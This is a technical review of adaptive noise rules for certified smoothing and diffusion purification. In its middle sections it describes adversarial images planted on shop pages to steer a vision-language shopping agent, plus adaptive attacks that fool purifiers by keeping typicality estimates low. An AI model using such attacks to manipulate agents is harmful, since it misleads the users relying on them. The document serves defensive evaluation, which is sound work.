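Here σ_b is a base level and m is a constant, set to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST. Moving an image by some distance changes d₂₀ by at most that distance, so the rule meets the limit on how fast the noise level can change.

Isolated images get more noise, on the reasoning that they probably lie far from any class boundary and can tolerate it, while dense clusters of training images tend to pull the boundary close. Purifiers also give atypical images more noise, but for a different reason.

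The rule hardly varies σ. On CIFAR-10, with σ_b = 0.12 and r = 0.01, an image at a distance of 10, roughly the average, gets σ = 0.126, and one at twice that distance gets 0.139.

Compared with a constant σ equal to σ_b, the rule certified more images when σ_b was 0.12 or 0.25 but generally fewer when it was 0.5, where the radii are longer and σ has more room to change. The clearest gain was that certified accuracy dropped less abruptly at limits such as 3.2σ. Clean accuracy stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10 it was 85.2% with the rule and 85.1% without it at σ_b = 0.12, 78.0% and 79.2% at 0.25, and 67.3% and 67.4% at 0.5. None of these differences, averaged over eight training runs, was statistically significant. On MNIST all the differences were below 0.1 percentage points. The rule did not make accuracy more even between classes.

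Those comparisons used classifiers trained with slightly more noise to match the rule's average σ. With r = 0.01, the rule lowered the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 classifiers by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

The rule uses more noise than σ_b on average, so Súkeník and colleagues also compared it with a constant σ equal to that average, 0.126 instead of 0.12. The gain in certified accuracy disappeared on both datasets, even at the lowest level. The improvement therefore came from more noise overall, with no sign that using the distances put the noise on the right images. The evaluation of SSNI lacks a comparison with constant noise of the same average.

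They suggest that pixel distances are a poor guide to where the class boundaries lie. The rule did help on synthetic data built so that isolated points were far from the boundary. In 60 dimensions, it raised accuracy from 83% to 85% by using a lower base noise level, and it also raised certified radii. In 400 dimensions, it did not change accuracy.

Certification took 15 to 20 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of about 15. On ImageNet, the required probabilities became too unstable to compute.

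### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual randomized smoothing avoids the speed limit by letting σ jump between a few values. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that σ needs to be constant only inside the certified ball. If σ(x) is the same everywhere within distance R_σ of the input, and the classifier smoothed at that level has a radius of R_c, then the prediction is safe within

R = min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof relies on the known result that, for smoothing at a fixed σ, σ · Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most the distance the input moves. A label with a lead of R_c can therefore lose its majority only if the input moves at least that far. While the input stays in the region where σ is constant, the argument involves only one noise level. The noisy copies can land far outside the region without affecting this, because σ depends on the input being classified, not on the copies.

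To establish R_σ, they treat the choice of σ as another classification problem and smooth that too:

1. The system makes noisy copies of the input at a fixed level, σ = 1.0, and denoises each with a diffusion model. A second network, the estimator, votes on whether to use 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The usual formula turns this vote into R_σ.
2. The system makes new copies at the chosen level and denoises them, and the classifier votes on the label. This gives R_c.
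3. The smaller radius is the certificate.

Suppose the estimator chooses a noise level of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and the classifier's p is 0.99. Ignoring sampling error, R_σ is 1.28 and R_c is 1.16, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 1.16. If the estimator chooses 0.5 with probability only 0.7, R_σ falls to 0.52 and becomes the certified radius, and a higher p would not raise it.

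Either vote can mislead by chance, so each gets half of the permitted error probability of 0.1%. This split reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies. The proofs have also been formalized in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, which is reassuring because some published certificates in this area have turned out to be invalid.

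Wang and colleagues had already used regions of constant σ in 2021, but their system created and stored the regions as test inputs arrived. The dual method chooses σ with a fixed function, so it doesn't need to store regions and its certificate doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

### What the estimator learns and costs

The estimator has to be trained. For every training image, Sun, Mao and Vechev run the certification at each candidate σ, using only 100 copies, and record the radii. The training target for each σ is

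exp(R_c at that σ) / (sum of exp(R_c) over all candidates).

If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels, the targets are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, which strongly favor the middle level. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are nearly equal, at 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, because choosing the wrong level reduces the radius by only 0.1. An extra term in the loss trains the estimator to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an image, which makes R_σ larger.

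The classifier doesn't need retraining, although fine-tuning it on the chosen noise levels helps. For CIFAR-10, the table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of images classified correctly and certified at the given radius. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, starts with the largest σ and moves to a smaller one if it can't certify the input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
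|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

Sun, Mao and Vechev emphasise gains over Multiscale of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. These gains are relative and amount to about 6 percentage points each. At radius 0, the dual method is 6 points worse.

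At every radius in the table, some fixed noise level σ beats the dual method when both use the same classifier. Even after fine-tuning, the dual method does worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every listed radius up to 1.25. Its advantage is coverage across radii, since σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0 and σ = 1.0 gives up 22 points of accuracy at radius 0. An operator who cares about only one radius would do better to choose the fixed σ that suits it.

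On ImageNet, with candidate noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, the fine-tuned version certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at a radius of 2.0. Without fine-tuning, the better fixed noise level for each radius certified 64.4% and 24.0%.

Giving the estimator more noise levels to choose from can lower certified accuracy. Adding 0.75 to the three candidates lowered it at every radius from 0 to 2.5. This may be because more candidates divide the inputs into smaller regions, so more inputs lie near a border between two levels and R_σ shrinks.

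Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and an average of 20.2 for Multiscale. The method can leave the classifier unchanged, but it still requires a lot of training. Training took about 19.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the whole process took around 5,900 GPU-hours, including about 42 hours on 128 GPUs to compute the training targets.

### Adapting the deletion rate to the length of a text

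Text needs another kind of smoothing because Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words. An attacker may also insert or delete words, which changes the length of the input. One solution is to delete each token (a word or part of a word) with some probability, classify many shortened copies and take the vote. The certificate then covers any change of up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions.

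Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the deletion probability depend on the text's length |x|:

ψ(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|).

They choose k so that a text of average length gets the minimum deletion rate, p_min. If p_min is 0.8 and the average length is 200 tokens, k is 40. A text of 400 tokens then gets a rate of 0.9, and one of 1,000 gets 0.96. Texts of all three lengths keep 40 tokens on average. The rule is based on the observation that long texts tolerate more deletion, because they usually contain several times the evidence needed to identify their class.

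The standard certificate fails here too, since a neighbouring text may have a different deletion rate. But r edits can change the length by at most r, so the system can compute every rate a neighbour could have. For each r, it checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, calculates how far the winning class's score could fall and the runner-up's could rise, and stops once the two could meet. The rate changes slowly with length: one extra token in the 400-token text raises it only from 0.9 to about 0.9002.

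When σ depends on image size, the ordinary certificate still applies. The attacks in question don't change the number of pixels, so an image and all its altered copies get the same σ.

In four text-classification tasks with the language model RoBERTa, AdaptDel and a tuned version called AdaptDel+ increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over methods with a fixed rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and searches for the best k for each group on the training set. On Yelp reviews, the gains were modest for the shorter half of the texts and substantial for the longest quarter, as expected from a rule that changes nothing for texts below average length.

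Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts in the median certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one more substitution in a text of 400 can multiply the count by several million, so this growth may amount to only four or five extra edits.

### Which of these rules use typicality

Only one of the four rules estimates how typical an input is.

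| Rule | What sets the strength | Typicality? | Why the certificate holds | Training for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Súkeník and colleagues | distance to the nearest training images | yes | σ changes slowly, and the proof allows for it | none |
| Alfarra and colleagues | the σ with the largest estimated radius | no | not valid at first; later a memory of earlier inputs | none, but a search for every input |
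| Sun, Mao and Vechev | a learned prediction of that σ | no | σ is constant inside the certified ball | an estimator network |
| Huang and colleagues | length of the text | no | edits change the length by a known amount | none; AdaptDel+ tunes k on training texts |

The best noise level σ for a certificate depends on the shape of the classifier's decision regions around the input, which typicality reflects only indirectly. A typical image of a cat may lie in a region so narrow that heavy noise would push most noisy copies out of it, while an unusual photograph of a ship may lie far from any decision boundary.

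A typicality rule could still use the dual method's theorem, which accepts any function that is constant near the input. Suppose the rule sets σ = 0.25 for images with d₂₀ below 10 and σ = 0.5 for the rest. Because d₂₀ can change by no more than the image moves, an image with a d₂₀ of 11.3 keeps its σ within a distance of 1.3. R_σ is then exactly 1.3, and finding it requires no trained estimator or extra vote. Neither paper tests such a rule. It would allow much larger differences in σ than Súkeník and colleagues could use, but their control experiment gives little reason to expect that choosing by pixel distance would select the right images. Distances between learned features might work better, but a small change in the image can change them abruptly, so this simple calculation of R_σ would no longer hold.

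## Measuring the gain on unfamiliar inputs against the loss on familiar ones

A rule that sets the perturbation strength for each input can raise accuracy on attacked images and still be a poor choice, because a fixed strength might have raised it just as much with the same loss of accuracy on unattacked familiar inputs. Few evaluations of purifiers compare defences when that loss is equal.

### A two-level rule

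The model that follows is an original simplification, not taken from a published study. Suppose a purifier has a weak and a strong noise level. It computes a typicality estimate that is higher for less typical inputs, and it uses the strong level for every input above a threshold. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs above the threshold, and d the detection rate, the share of attacked inputs above it. Then

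clean cost = weak cost + f · (strong cost − weak cost),

robust accuracy = weak value + d · (strong value − weak value).

Lowering the threshold raises both f and d. Plotting d against f gives the typicality estimate's ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The two formulas shift and stretch the axes, so plotting robust accuracy against the loss in clean accuracy gives a curve of the same shape. The purifier sets the two ends of this curve, and the typicality estimate determines how far it rises above the straight line between them.

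As an invented example, suppose the weak level lowers clean accuracy by 1 point and gives 30% robust accuracy, while the strong level lowers clean accuracy by 10 points and gives 75% robust accuracy. Suppose also that the estimates for clean and attacked inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, with the attacked average two standard deviations higher. If 5% of clean inputs exceed the threshold for the strong level, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average, and about 64% of attacked inputs exceed it. Clean accuracy then falls by 1 + 0.05 × 9, or 1.45 points, and robust accuracy is 30 + 0.64 × 45, or about 59%. Giving the strong level to a random 5% of all inputs would lower clean accuracy by the same 1.45 points but give only about 32% robust accuracy.

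The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and so the clean cost at 1.45 points, and varies the distance between the averages.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Attacked inputs detected | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 71% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% |
| 1 | 26% | 42% |
| 0 | 5% | 32% |
| −0.5 | 2% | 31% |

At a distance of zero, attacked inputs look as typical as clean ones, and the rule does no better than chance. In the last row, attacked inputs look more typical than clean ones, and the rule does slightly worse than chance.

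The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. With the averages two standard deviations apart, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives the highest overall accuracy if attackers alter about 5% of inputs. If they alter 1%, the best rate is about 0.6%, which detects only 31% of attacks. An operator who rarely faces attacks should therefore perturb most of them only weakly, unless a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

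The model rests on some assumptions that favour the defence. It assigns each flagged clean input the average loss from the strong level, although unusual inputs may lose more. It assumes that the strong level works equally well on detected and undetected attacks, although the largest perturbations are probably both the easiest to detect and the hardest to remove. It also assumes that the attacker ignores the rule. An attacker who knows the rule can look for perturbations with low estimates, which moves the defence down the table.

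Random assignment is also an easy baseline to beat. A fixed level between the weak and strong ones may do better than a random mixture of the two, so a rule must also be compared with a fixed intermediate level. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a similar purifier for audio, which uses a gate to determine when to apply strong purification. Its ablation compares the gated purifier with uniform purification at the strong level and at the level that worked best for each deepfake detector.

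### Fixed and estimated noise on web pages

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared SSNI with a fixed noise level that lowers performance on clean inputs by the same amount. Their protocol, AgenticPure, tests how well purifiers protect an agent, a program that acts on what a screen shows. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. It receives a 960 × 540 pixel shop page with five products, each with a photograph from ImageNet, and has to choose the one that matches the search.

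The attacker controls the photograph of one wrong product and wants the agent to choose it. The attack may change each colour value by up to 64 levels out of 255. These changes are visible, but two annotators recognised the products at least as well as in clean photographs. The attacker knows the agent's model and task but not the purifier. Lin and colleagues prepared eight perturbations for each page and scored every defence on the worst one. Five were low-frequency (broad and smooth), and three were made to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

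The purifier's diffusion model works on 256 × 256-pixel images. One purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, lost 16.5 points of clean accuracy when pages were shrunk to that size, compared with 3.0 points at native resolution. Lin and colleagues therefore cut each page into overlapping tiles, purified them separately and blended the results. SSNI set a noise level for each tile, using its published constants and reference values from clean pages.

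They then looked for a fixed level that lowered clean accuracy as much as SSNI did. Levels are fractions of the diffusion schedule, so 0.175 means step 175 of 1,000. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 200 clean and 60 attacked pages. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 93.0%.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSNI, estimated for each tile | 90.5 | 56.7 |
| Fixed at 0.175 | 90.5 | 75.0 |
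| Fixed at 0.048, SSNI's average on attacked pages | 91.5 | 33.3 |

When the loss on clean inputs was equal, the fixed level was 18.3 points more robust (95% interval 8.3 to 30.0). Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 273 new attacked pages from product classes that weren't in the first set, and the gap was 17.9 points (interval 12.8 to 23.4).

Their explanation is that SSNI's estimator hardly distinguishes low-frequency perturbations from clean content. On the tiles over the attacked photograph, the average estimated level was 0.0785 before the attack and rose by only 0.0008 after it. On the standard schedule, SSNI therefore added noise with a standard deviation of about 33 brightness levels to these tiles, compared with about 67 for the fixed level. This is consistent with the score norm, which is known to respond mostly to fine detail. But the explanation may be incomplete, because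 SSNI also scored 56.7% against the three hardened perturbations alone, and Lin and colleagues report estimated levels only for the low-frequency ones.

In the last row of the table, SSNI was 23.3 points more robust than a fixed noise level equal to its average, but this may be because it responded to busy parts of the page rather than to the attack. A shop page has large areas that are nearly blank, and SSNI gave the tiles over the photograph more noise than the average tile even when the photograph was clean. A fixed level of 0.1, not far above SSNI's level on those tiles, kept 51.7%. Comparing the methods at equal loss on clean inputs, which is the loss that affects an operator, favoured the fixed level instead.

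The fixed levels also show how good an estimate of typicality would have to be to match them. A level of 0.025 lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and kept 27.1% under attack, while a level of 0.2 lowered it by 4.0 points and kept 85.0%. Mixing these two at random to match SSNI's clean loss of 2.5 points would keep about 61%, compared with 75.0% for the fixed level with that loss. In the two-level model, a rule that switches between 0.025 and 0.2 would match that fixed level if it applied the higher level to 83% of attacked inputs and 58% of clean ones. For this, the estimates for clean and attacked inputs would need to differ by only about 0.7 standard deviations. The calculation is rough because the intervals around these clean losses are several points wide, but it suggests that a moderately good estimate could beat a fixed level on these pages.

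The other input-dependent methods did no better. DiffCAP, which stops adding noise when the embedding stabilizes, kept 30.0% and lost 1.0 point of clean accuracy. The fixed level of 0.1 kept 51.7% with the same loss. Four variants with other encoders or thresholds kept between 28.3% and 35.0%. Divide-and-Conquer uses an attention mask to decide where to add more noise. Removing the mask changed its clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and its robust accuracy by 3.3 points, which is within the uncertainty.

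### Why SSNI did better in its own evaluation

The gains that Sun and colleagues measured for SSNI don't contradict this result, because they tested much smaller perturbations, which raised the score norm on CIFAR-10. In the two-level model, the averages for clean and attacked inputs were some distance apart in their tests but almost equal on the shop pages.

SSNI also did well when Lin and colleagues limited the attack to 8 levels. On 126 photographs with questions about the text in them, the agent's accuracy was 84.7% with SSNI, 87.6% with Divide-and-Conquer and 22.8% without a defence. They don't report results for a fixed noise level that lowers accuracy on clean inputs as much as SSNI does, so this test doesn't show whether estimating the noise level for each input helped.

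The comparison on shop pages used SSNI at only one setting. Its shared level for ImageNet is 0.15, chosen for much weaker attacks, and with an offset b of zero no tile could have received more than that. Raising the shared level would have increased both robustness and the loss of clean accuracy, so a fair test of the rule would compare the two methods' full curves of robustness against clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues checked their version of SSNI on ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 72.3%, close to the published 70.3%, but they don't report a similar check of its robust accuracy.

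A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave a similar result. Against the hardened perturbations, SSNI kept 30.0% and a fixed level of 0.2 kept 78.3%. This comparison isn't quite matched, because the fixed level lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and SSNI didn't lower it at all.

These results come from one kind of generated web page, on which an agent makes a single choice among five ImageNet photographs. The attacks were visible, and the attacker didn't know the defence. The results show that a rule for setting the perturbation strength can work against one kind of attack and do worse than a constant strength against another. They don't show that every typicality estimate fails on web pages, or that SSNI fails on ordinary photographs under small perturbations.

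Lin and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker knew the defence and optimised the perturbation through it. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 50.8% on 60 pages with the fixed level of 0.2, and from 45.0% to 30.0% on 20 pages with SSNI. These results don't establish how the fixed level compares with SSNI against an informed attacker when both lose the same accuracy on clean inputs, because the two tests differed in that loss and in the number of pages, and the level of 0.175 was not tested.

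### How far to trust a robust accuracy

Better attacks have greatly lowered the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for attacks with a budget of 8 brightness levels.

| Purifier | Change to the test | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | gradients taken directly through a shortened purification | 74.4 | 46.8 | Lee and Kim |
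| GDMP | the same | 75.6 | 24.1 | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | corrected gradients, any failure in ten purifications counts | 36.9 | 17.2 | Kassis and colleagues |
| MimicDiffusion | corrected gradients, any failure in 128 purifications counts | 92.7 | 2.7 | Kassis and colleagues |

Gradients through the full denoising process take too much memory, so researchers have used substitutes. The original DiffPure tests used the adjoint method, which recomputes the path with a numerical solver and depends on the solver's accuracy. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through a purification with fewer steps, and DiffPure lost 27.5 points. They recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack, which left DiffPure at 63.6%. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and used full gradients averaged over many runs.

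GDMP's higher figure came from BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), an attack that calculates gradients as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is close for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image. A diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably, so the attacker's gradient points the wrong way. The audio study with the gated purifier used BPDA for its adaptive attack, so its results may overstate the purifier's robustness.

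Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in programs that were meant to compute the full gradient. Some ran the denoiser at slightly different time steps in the backward pass because of rounding. Others left out the gradient through the guidance, which some purifiers use to pull the result towards the original image. MimicDiffusion depends on the input only through guidance, so earlier attacks on it had almost no useful gradient. With correct gradients and a single purification per image, DiffPure's accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 62.1% in an earlier study. Sun and colleagues measured close to 48.1% for DiffPure in their SSNI tests, so their baseline doesn't look inflated by that standard.

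Testing with a single purification also understates the risk. Purification is random, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can submit the same image again. If each purification has a 10% chance of failing, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender can respond by purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, voting over ten purifications left DiffPure at 39.5%.

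Their low-frequency attack defeated the vote too. It spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 2.7% and 3.1% on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers, and 0% on ImageNet with three. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two standard purifiers and also measured 0%, while its own method and another recent one remained much more accurate. The low-frequency perturbations on the shop pages were far less effective against fixed noise, probably because the attacker didn't know about the purifier.

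A weak attack overstates the robustness of both defences in a comparison, and it may overstate one more than the other. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with a form of guidance that preserves the structure of the image. The guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8%. Under BPDA, the weaker attack, robust accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 74.0%, but under PGD with direct gradients it fell from 38.4% to 6.9%.

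A strength rule could benefit from a weak attack in the same way if the attacker doesn't try to lower the noise level, as in the SSNI tests. Weak noise may also make the attack easier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that purifiers resist attacks mainly because their randomness hides effective attack directions, not because they remove the perturbation. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a short diffusion makes the gradients easier to compute. An attacker who keeps the typicality estimate low therefore faces noise that hides less of the perturbation and gradients that are easier to compute.

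### Damage to rare but legitimate inputs

The average loss on clean inputs doesn't show how that loss is distributed among them. In the two-level example, all the false alarms fall on the least typical 5% of clean inputs. If the clean inputs are sorted by typicality into ten equal groups, half of the least typical group gets the strong level and loses 10 points, while the other half loses 1. That group loses 5.5 points on average, and every other group loses 1.0. A fixed level with the same overall loss might take about 1.45 points from each group.

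The real difference is probably larger, because the purifier's diffusion model was trained on few images like the rare ones and so restores them less accurately. If flagged inputs lose 30 points at the strong level instead of 10, the least typical group loses 15.5 points, but the average loss over all inputs rises only from 1.45 to 2.45 points. An operator who looks only at the average may accept a rule that fails on about one in six of the least typical inputs.

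This argument is inferred from how such rules work, as neither Sun and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report accuracy loss on clean inputs by typicality. The loss may also fall on unexpected inputs, because the typicality estimate doesn't directly measure how rare an input is. A score norm may rate a common photograph of gravel as atypical because of its fine texture, and a rare animal against a smooth sky as typical. It therefore makes sense to measure this loss by class and recording conditions as well.

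### A test procedure

An operator who has a working purifier and a candidate rule could test them as follows.

1. Collect a reference set of clean inputs from the place where the system will run. Keep it separate from the inputs used to set constants and from the final test. Lin and colleagues went further and used different product classes in their final test.

2. Run the purifier at several fixed strengths, including zero, and at several settings of the rule. Compare the rule with the strongest fixed level that costs no more clean accuracy. Zero belongs on the list because purification can do harm. One classifier that had been trained to resist attacks kept 69.0% on its own in Lee and Kim's tests, but 58.2% behind a purifier at step 100.

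3. Use the same sampler and the same way of combining repeated purifications for both. On questions about text in photographs, Lin and colleagues measured a clean cost of 10.8 points for one purifier when they averaged four purified copies and 4.0 when they took a vote over twenty.

4. Give each attacked input a strength drawn at random from those that the rule gave to clean inputs. This is the random assignment of the two-level model. If robust accuracy hardly falls, the rule wasn't recognising attacks.

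5. Attack the rule and the fixed level with full knowledge of each. For the rule, the attacker should minimise the typicality estimate as well as cause a mistake, with several weights on the two aims. Include low-frequency perturbations, and repeat each purification many times.

6. Measure run time, and offer the fixed level the same amount. SSNI took 12.4 seconds per purified copy of a shop page, compared with 1.1 for a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer. Extra copies can be a better use of the time. At step 200, a vote over 40 purifications raised DiffPure-style clean accuracy by 8.2 points in Lee and Kim's tests and left robust accuracy about the same.

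7. Report clean cost for each tenth of the clean inputs, sorted by the typicality estimate, and for each class.

The last step needs many more clean inputs than most evaluations use. With 200 clean pages, each tenth contains 20, so one page changes that tenth's result by 5 percentage points. With 5,000 images, each tenth contains 500, so one image changes it by only 0.2 points. Clean tests need no attack, and at SSNI's 4.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, testing 5,000 images takes a little over six hours on one GPU.

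Running the attacks takes the most compute, and small differences between defences are hard to detect on a small test set. Suppose two defences give different outcomes on 10% of 512 attacked images. The 95% interval for the difference in robust accuracy is then about ±2.7 points, so a one-point gain could be due to chance. Testing both defences on the same images still gives a much more precise comparison than testing them on separate sets.

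Two checks help to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. First, running the attack for longer should barely change accuracy. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart, accuracy at the fixed level of 0.2 fell from 95% to 80% on 20 pages, so the shorter attack had stopped too soon. Second, accuracy should collapse when the attack's budget becomes very large. In their test on 10 pages, it fell from 80% at a budget of 8 brightness levels to 35% at 128.

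### Signs that a rule is failing

An operator can detect some problems before measuring accuracy by logging the typicality estimate and chosen perturbation strength for every input and looking for these patterns.

| What the operator sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Clean and attacked inputs get nearly the same strengths | the estimate doesn't respond to this kind of attack |
| Nearly all inputs get the highest or the lowest strength | the scale is wrong, and the rule acts like a fixed level |
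| One new reference image changes many strengths | the rule depends on the extremes of the reference set, as SSNI's linear rule does |
| Strengths on clean inputs drift over the months | the inputs have changed and the reference set is out of date |
| Successful attacks mostly have low estimates | attackers can make perturbations that look typical |
| The gain disappears at equal clean cost | the rule only changed the average strength |
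| One class or one tenth of the clean inputs bears most of the cost | the rule treats rare inputs as attacks |
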